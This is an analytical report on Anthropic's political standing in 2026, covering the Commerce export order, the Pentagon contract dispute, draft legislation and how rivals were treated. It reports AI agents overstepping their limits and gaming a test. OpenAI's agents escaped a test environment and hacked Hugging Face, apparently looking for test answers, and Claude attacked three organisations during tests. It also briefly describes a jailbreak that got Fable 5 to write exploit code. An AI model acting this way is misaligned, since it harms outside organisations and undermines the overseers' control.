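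Anthropic's model thus changed federal policy more than its lobbying did. A developer with no reputation for safety could have caused the same alarm with the same model, so the episode is only weak evidence that officials were listening to Anthropic's arguments. But they adopted a mild version of something the company had long recommended.

Amodei immediately asked for more. His 10 June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared AI policy to Tolkien's slow-moving Treebeard. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted Trump's order to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic also proposed fines linked to a developer's global revenue. Quartz (2026) reports that the company wanted state rules to stay in place unless Congress passed a law at least as strict as Anthropic's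 proposal.

The House draft would instead have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, labour and civil society groups all objected to parts of it. State lawmakers feared losing their powers again (Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026)). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) notes that the White House was sceptical of any strict duties on companies. That scepticism applied to every developer, so it is doubtful that Anthropic would have got mandatory testing even if it had been better liked.

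### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos was available only to selected organisations, for defending computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its older models stayed available.

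The government cited national security, but Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern. Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

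Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same flaws, and all eight other models it tested could write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic was defending itself, but independent experts largely agreed. According to Roytburg's *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026), dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model built to write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, said the usual remedy is to tell the company and let it fix the problem.

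Officials had some reason for caution. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and only Fable's safeguards kept those abilities from the general public. Any report that someone had bypassed them deserved a quick investigation. It is less clear why the investigation required an order with immediate effect, particularly one that let American users keep a model considered too dangerous for foreigners.

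The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable's users regained access on 1 July. DW reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, set conditions in a letter, including that Anthropic proactively detect and address security risks. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

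Anthropic probably lost little revenue directly, since Fable had been on sale for only three days and customers could go back to the models they had used the week before. The fix, a new filter, blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which brings in most of the company's money.

Anthropic must keep Fable customers' data for 30 days, a rule that Kharazian attributed to regulators. In the June statement, however, Anthropic presented the rule as its own measure for investigating jailbreaks and admitted that it "carries real costs for us with customers". If Anthropic's account is right, the sales it lost over data retention resulted from its own safety policy.

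None of the government's stated reasons concerned effective altruism. Hegseth celebrated the order by posting that the Pentagon had been right to kick Anthropic out "forever", but there is no record that he took part in Commerce's decision. A refusal may again have been involved. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If officials asked before 12 June, they may have issued the order because he refused.

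### Whether OpenAI faced the same

On 22 June, while the government was still restricting both of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) could not establish why OpenAI was free to go ahead. GPT-5.5-Cyber was comparable to Mythos 5, though not to Fable, since OpenAI meant it for security firms and researchers and anyone could buy Fable.

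Four days later, OpenAI limited its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to around 20 government-approved organisations at the government's request, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and said it didn't want this to become the long-term default. According to a source in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline.

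The government therefore restricted both developers over the same kind of risk, but it treated Anthropic more roughly. OpenAI received a request before its launch and could plan for it, while Anthropic received an order three days after its launch and had to cut off paying customers that evening. Bad relations between Anthropic and the government could explain the difference, but so could the timing of Amazon's report, which arrived when Fable was already on sale.

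These explanations are almost impossible to tell apart because there are no published criteria. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the country now had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. In Roytburg and Nolan (2026), *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, critics warn that this kind of system lets officials discriminate between companies and leaves a mistreated company with nowhere to appeal. An unpopular developer has more to fear from such a system than from a strict law that applies to everyone.

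### The draft bill of October

That fear seems to have shaped what Anthropic asked for next. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress (Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026)). By then Obernolte and Trahan had introduced their own bill as the FRONTIER Act.

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.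 Lansing was taken aback by the figure of 50 people, but the thresholds come from California's laws.

The June order would almost certainly have been unlawful under these rules. Commerce would have had to show a judge that the Amazon technique threatened a catastrophe, but the known evidence was a few minor flaws that other models could also find. In its June statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The draft would put that principle into law and protect the developer very strongly.

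Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made several objections:

- Outside evaluators would check the developers' models, but they could certify themselves, with no licence and no official standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.
- The court would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public, with no matching duty to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.
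- The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.
- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

Hashim did find that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, such as its rules on security and on AI that automates AI research. The FRONTIER Act would also override most of the same state laws. But Anthropic had said in June that state rules should survive unless Congress matched Anthropic's own strict proposal, and four months later it was circulating a bill that would replace them with looser rules. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

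Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared government enforcement against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. His explanation fits the timing. If he is right, the administration's hostility hurt Anthropic politically in a way that no list of lost votes would show, because it pushed the company to ask for weaker regulation than it had wanted. The draft could also reflect the commercial interests of a developer preparing to sell shares, and both motives probably played a part.

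The leak hurt Anthropic with its most likely supporters. Within days, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's reply

Amodei asked for much more in November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and let the government block risky training as well as releases. It would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", repeating a charge he had made in October 2025.

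When Sacks made the same accusation in August, Amodei replied that whether regulation helps big companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", Fortune reported. That is the right test, and the waiting period does fairly well on it. Suppose Anthropic finishes a much stronger model 90 days before its nearest rival. If it must then wait 90 days before using that model for research, it loses its whole lead. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models would hardly be affected.

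The charge is stronger against the plan's fixed costs. Resident evaluators and repeated outside tests are cheap for a company with Anthropic's revenue, but could be a serious burden for a newcomer about to reach the frontier. Sacks's objection would be reasonable if he limited it to such newcomers.

| Measure | Anthropic's position | Outcome | Did opponents invoke EA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year bar on state AI laws, 2025 | Against | The Senate removed it, 99–1 | Not in the main case for it, which was about a patchwork of laws |
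| California's SB 53, 2025 | For | In force since January 2026 | Yes, Krishnan in October 2025 |
| Trump's order on a single federal standard, December 2025 | Wanted one national standard, with duties to disclose | Signed, but SB 53 still took effect | Not in its stated aims |
| Trump's order on testing models, June 2026 | For, but wanted the tests to be mandatory | Signed, with voluntary tests | Not in the reported debate |
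| Great American AI Act, later the FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Wanted state laws kept unless Congress matched its own proposal | Still before Congress in October | Not in the reported objections |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Its own proposal | The company promised to revise it | No, the main critics were safety advocates |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Its own proposal | No law so far | Not in Sacks's reported reply, though officials had used EA against the September call for a slowdown |

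Krishnan's remark is the only clear use of the effective-altruism label in this list, and he made it after SB 53 had become law. Critics often used the label to attack Anthropic as a company but rarely used it in arguments over particular measures, where they relied mostly on the terms "patchwork" and "regulatory capture".

### Money in the 2026 elections

Silicon Valley companies and investors had put more than $100 million into new super PACs by the autumn of 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Gizmodo. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The best known of the new ones, Leading the Future, got its early money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and opposed candidates who wanted strict state regulation of AI.

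Anthropic joined the contest in February 2026, when it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. That was a fifth of the $100 million on the other side, but far more than the company's usual political spending. Gizmodo reported that it spent $910,000 on lobbying in one period in 2025. Trump and Hegseth acted against the company about two weeks after the gift, so the gift is unlikely to have improved its standing with either of them.

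The Democrats won the midterm elections in November. The result is weak evidence of which side's money was better spent, because both networks supported Republicans as well as Democrats, and voters also cared about the economy and a war. AI money is more likely to have mattered in primaries, where few people vote and a million dollars of advertising can have a large effect. Even in primaries, a committee can improve its record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

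The spending may matter more as a signal to other politicians. Before 2026, a legislator who sponsored an AI safety bill could expect well-funded opposition and no comparable help. Anthropic's gift gave such legislators some hope of support. It also strengthened the complaint that Anthropic was buying influence over its own regulation, which critics could make without mentioning the founders' philosophy.

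### The warning to investors

In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could harm its business by bringing "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, lists the forms this might take: investigations, selective use of the rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for staff. Anthropic also said it could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" (Political Wire, *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing*, 2026), facing enforcement that rivals in a similar position might not.

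The filing doesn't name Trump, but it lists the open disputes, including the Pentagon case, the possible return of the export controls, and a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry. Antitrust officials might also examine Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. A big technology company could expect some of this under any administration, and the filing doesn't show that officials opened the FTC inquiry because of Anthropic's views.

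The company named its "public positions, stated values, policy advocacy, or statements by our executives" among the causes of political criticism. Effective altruism could come under "stated values", but the other three are things Anthropic has said or done in public debate. Lansing also quotes a warning that regulators have used the company's safety disclosures as grounds to scrutinise it more closely than "less transparent competitors". If so, a developer that publishes its models' faults attracts closer scrutiny even when nobody dislikes its philosophy.

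Anthropic told investors that it would probably continue to make political contributions and to advocate rules that could slow its own growth. The strong demand for its shares three weeks later suggests that the political risk deterred few investors.

### Lost access against other influence

Amodei had little access to the White House for most of this period. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* noted his absence from its events in 2025, when other technology executives were courting Trump, and officials later advised against a meeting with the president. But in September 2026 he attended Trump's summit for AI executives and dined privately with him beforehand. Lansing reports that they discussed AI regulation, though no details became public. Officials' views of effective altruism did not prevent the dinner, even though the Department of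 War was attacking the movement by name that month and Trump mocked Amodei online as a "perfect little angel".

Access to officials also helps less than it seems to. Altman had much better relations with Trump, but OpenAI still had to hold back GPT-5.6, and its call for a slowdown was rejected. The main advantage of good relations in 2026 was that OpenAI knew what officials wanted before it launched a model, while Anthropic found out afterwards.

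Anthropic kept more of its influence in the states than in Washington. SB 53 survived a year of federal threats, and New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws that Congress would also have to override. In Washington, Anthropic's models helped bring about a bipartisan bill, though the company then lost some trust among the bill's supporters because of the leaked draft. Public concern about AI has also helped, because it gives legislators a reason to regulate whether or not they like Anthropic. Hashim thinks AI safety became far more important politically after a summer of incidents with rogue AI agents, and most Americans already saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

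The company has therefore probably lost some influence over how federal departments use their discretion, but little over which laws pass. The EA label seems to explain only a small part of the loss. The administration already disliked strict regulation when it turned against Anthropic, and the company's refusals, its Democratic ties and its role in California gave officials enough reasons to distrust it. If partisan ties were the main problem, Anthropic should find the new Congress easier to work with. It may gain less than it hopes, because the departments that issued the export order and the supply chain label will answer to Trump until January 2029.

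## Have developers without the association been treated better?

OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI kept their Pentagon business in 2026, while Anthropic lost its. Outside the Pentagon, Anthropic's rivals were treated no better. When several developers' models broke into outside computer systems during tests that summer, California sued OpenAI but not Anthropic. When four AI leaders called for a slowdown in September, President Trump dismissed the idea without distinguishing between them.

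These cases are useful because the companies did similar things but have different reputations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ effective altruists too, but few people think of either as an effective-altruist company. If the label caused most of the damage to Anthropic, its rivals should have suffered less when they behaved the same way.

### The Pentagon's terms for other developers

xAI agreed first. By 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, it had signed a deal to put its Grok model into classified systems for all lawful uses, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). There are no reported exceptions. Officials insisted that Google and OpenAI would have to accept the same standard.

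OpenAI reached its agreement late on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's post about Anthropic. Sam Altman said the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require "human responsibility for the use of force" (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026)). Tom's Hardware overstated the similarity when it concluded that the Pentagon had accepted "functionally identical conditions" to the ones it had just rejected, as the contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) shows.

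OpenAI's agreement allows "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic refused. It also bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If a commander wanted a drone to choose and attack its own targets, Anthropic's ban would have ruled out Claude regardless of the law, while OpenAI's clause would rule out its model only if an existing rule required a human decision. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the department could not loosen the clause by changing its policy later.

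OpenAI's surveillance terms came closer to Anthropic's. The first version barred only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. That partly addresses Amodei's worry about surveillance that existing laws were not written to cover. But the new clause covers only intentional surveillance, and it opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could use to narrow it.

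| Developer | "Any lawful use" | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Control of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | refused | complete ban on lethal autonomous warfare | complete ban on mass surveillance | none once the Pentagon has installed a model |
| OpenAI | accepted | ban only where existing rules require human control | ban on deliberate surveillance, from 2 March | OpenAI |
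| Google | accepted | stated limit, but no veto | stated limit, but no veto | Google, which must adjust them on request |
| xAI | accepted | no reported ban | no reported ban | not reported |

Google reached its deal with the Pentagon in the last week of April. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that it apparently limits domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But Google cannot veto any use, and it must change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

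Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, called "all lawful use" highly unusual language when the Pentagon demanded it of Anthropic. By early May, the language was close to standard. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms by then and that only Anthropic had refused.

No developer kept bans like Anthropic's and stayed. OpenAI came closest. Its surveillance clause may be almost as strong as Anthropic's ban in practice, but OpenAI had first accepted that the law would set the limits.

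### Why OpenAI's deal still looks like unequal treatment

OpenAI kept more practical control over its models than Anthropic had. The Pentagon can use them only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs and updates the filters that check for forbidden uses, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon asked Claude nor change a model after installation. Yet Emil Michael justified excluding Anthropic partly by saying that the company might disable or alter Claude during a battle. OpenAI could interfere much more easily because it runs its own filters in the cloud, so the Pentagon accepted a greater risk of interference from OpenAI than the one it had cited against Anthropic.

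The EA label is one possible reason for this, but there are several others. One is OpenAI's bargaining power. Claude had been the only model in the military's most sensitive systems, and in February the Pentagon went back to OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency", as one of Axios's sources put it, because it might soon need a replacement. That gave the Pentagon good reason to be generous to OpenAI. OpenAI had also stayed out of the public argument that so annoyed Hegseth and Michael.

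The developers also differ in their political ties. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's main super PAC in 2025. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help elect Trump. Amodei had endorsed Kamala Harris.

OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. Michael sent Amodei new contract language on 4 March, but it is unclear whether that language matched OpenAI's. If it did, Anthropic turned down a deal its rival had accepted, and unequal treatment would explain less of the outcome.

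### A company that said no and stayed

The best test of the effective-altruism label would be a developer without it that refused the Pentagon something, and Google has done so twice. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Two months later the Pentagon admitted Google's Gemini models to its classified networks. In 2018, during Trump's first term, Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Google gave in and let the contract lapse, and the Pentagon did not blacklist the company.

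Google's experience suggests that officials can tolerate an ethical objection, at least from a company they don't already dislike. But Google only declined to build something, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep supplying a product the military was already using while limiting how it was used. Most customers would find that harder to accept than a supplier leaving.

Amodei had offered to help the department switch providers, so Hegseth could have treated Anthropic as the Pentagon treated Google in 2018. But the officials and the importance of the technology had both changed since then.

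### The break-ins of summer 2026

The largest break-in was by OpenAI's agents, which escaped from a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to California's complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Hugging Face said the agents got into five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

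Anthropic soon disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In a September assessment, Anthropic said that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to real systems. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models, according to CNN and *The Indian Express*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November. He alleges that it misled the public about its safety practices, and he calls its conduct a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order the company to change those practices and give up any profits from them (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

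The state is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. How much that comes to depends on what the court counts as a violation. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents. If each counted once, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for a company with OpenAI's revenue. If the court instead counted a million misled users, the same formula would give $5 billion.

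OpenAI complained that Bonta had singled it out for a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)). He has not sued Anthropic over similar failures, but he had reasons to start with OpenAI. Its attack was much bigger, and it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to the complaint. Bonta also already had a binding agreement with the company. When he cleared its restructuring in 2025, he required security commitments, including a committee to review each model (Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026)).

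Party may be part of the explanation. Bonta is a Democrat, and Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, so he may have been readier to trust it. But party can't explain everything, because Republicans have also acted against OpenAI. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined a coalition of states demanding answers about the breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Florida's, James Uthmeier, had filed what he described as the first state lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, including children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By November at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which probably protects it from such lawsuits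 better than any reputation could.

The European Commission has so far treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike. In October it sent both requests for information, asking among other things whether the breaches had affected European organisations. It is now preparing formal investigations of both, which could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Some legal experts doubt that the law covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the models were still being tested.

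The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. If Anthropic's 2026 revenue comes to about $53.5 billion, the maximum would be

0.03 × $53.5 billion ≈ $1.6 billion,

or four times the middle estimate of what the Pentagon exclusion cost it that year. Anthropic could thus lose more over a safety failure of a kind its rivals shared than over the quarrel in which Hegseth named effective altruism.

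Google and Meta have no strong public link to effective altruism, and neither appears in the Commission's reported plans. But OpenAI has no strong link either and is in more trouble than Anthropic, so the association can't explain which companies the plans leave out. The size of each breach, and how soon the company admitted it, are more plausible explanations.

### Four leaders, one call for a slowdown

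The four calls for caution in September are the closest match because they came within nine hours of each other. On the morning of 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that developers had to pace their work on the most powerful models. An hour later, Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that evening, but added that the details needed work (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

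Trump rejected an AI slowdown days after CEOs called for one. He conceded that guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He did not name any company.

After leaving his White House post, David Sacks dared both Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He wanted product liability lawsuits, rather than an approval system, to discipline developers (Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

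In October 2025 Sacks accused only Anthropic of regulatory capture, but he accused OpenAI of it too once OpenAI took a similar position. Hardly anyone calls OpenAI an effective-altruist company, so this is some of the best evidence that he was objecting to the policy rather than to the association.

The treatment did diverge over the next two weeks. The Department of War attacked effective altruism by name, and the memo by Trump's adviser singled out Amodei. But Amodei had also started the debate, and critics usually target the author of a proposal first. His proposals were the most detailed of any executive's, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), while the other three had mostly endorsed them in posts on X.

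Altman is a harder case for that explanation of the memo. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a long text calling for mandatory national safety requirements and for international ways of deciding when development should slow or stop. Although that position is fairly close to Amodei's, the memo's author still chose Amodei.

Musk's case helps to separate the effect of philosophy from that of party. He has warned about AI for more than a decade, and in 2022 he recommended a book by William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, as "a close match for my philosophy", but he is now a major Republican donor. The memo did not target him or Altman, who had given to Democrats but reconciled with Trump. Amodei had a history with EA and had not repaired his relations with the administration. The two comparisons suggest that neither a past interest in the movement nor past donations to Democrats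 was enough to make a target of someone who got on with Trump.

On 29 September Trump and six technology leaders, including Amodei, Brockman, Musk and Google's Sundar Pichai, signed a voluntary accord that gave all the companies the same deal (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. They also agreed to stop their systems from hacking others in unintended ways (Kumar, 2026, *Trump's AI summit*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball describes it as self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

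Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as requiring signatories to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had opposed a coordinated slowdown, signed the same text as Amodei, who had proposed one. Amodei did not get worse terms than the other signatories, despite the attacks on his philosophy.

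### What so few cases can support

| Conduct | Anthropic | Rivals | Differences besides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on military use | excluded | OpenAI, Google and xAI kept or won contracts | they accepted "any lawful use"; better relations with Trump; the Pentagon needed a replacement |
| Break-ins during tests | likely EU investigation | the same for OpenAI, plus a lawsuit by California | OpenAI's larger attack, its disclosures and its earlier agreement with the state |
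| Call for a slowdown | call rejected; Amodei attacked by name | call rejected; fewer personal attacks | Amodei wrote the plan; he had already fallen out with the administration |

The Pentagon comparison covers seven companies: Anthropic and the six that accepted the clause. Anthropic is the only one that refused it, the only one with a strong link to effective altruism, and the only one the Pentagon excluded. If the department had chosen a company at random, it would have had a 1/7 chance of picking the one that refused and the same chance of picking the one with the link. The comparison therefore can't show whether the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because of its refusal or because of the association.

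Anthropic's own history is slightly better evidence. The Pentagon signed a contract with it in July 2025, when it was already associated with effective altruism but had not yet refused the clause. The evidence doesn't include a developer without that association that insists on the same bans and won't give way. Google's withdrawals are only loosely similar.

OpenAI's contract supports a good argument that the association hurt Anthropic. OpenAI claimed the same two red lines as Anthropic, added a third, kept control of its own filters and got its agreement within hours. Officials who feared a supplier's interference should have been more worried by that arrangement. They evidently trusted OpenAI more, and Hegseth's post named effective altruism as part of what he disliked about Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department had also treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI over models of similar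 power. The association could have made officials less willing to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt even if no legal memorandum mentioned it.

The argument on the other side is that the rough treatment came almost entirely from the Trump administration and its allies. State prosecutors of both parties have been harder on OpenAI, and the European Commission is treating the two companies alike. Even within Trump's circle, Sacks made the same charge against both companies once they both wanted a slowdown. If a reputation for effective altruism put officials off in general, it should have hurt Anthropic in Sacramento and Brussels as well. The harm was largely confined to Washington, which is what bad relations with one administration would produce.

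The second argument is stronger, but it doesn't rule out that the label had some effect inside the administration. Conservatives had more reason than European regulators to dislike effective altruism, so a penalty that appeared only in Washington could mean that only Trump's officials minded the label. Against this, the same officials signed a contract with Anthropic in 2025, before the quarrel, and an accord with it in 2026, after the quarrel, while its founders' history with the movement stayed the same.
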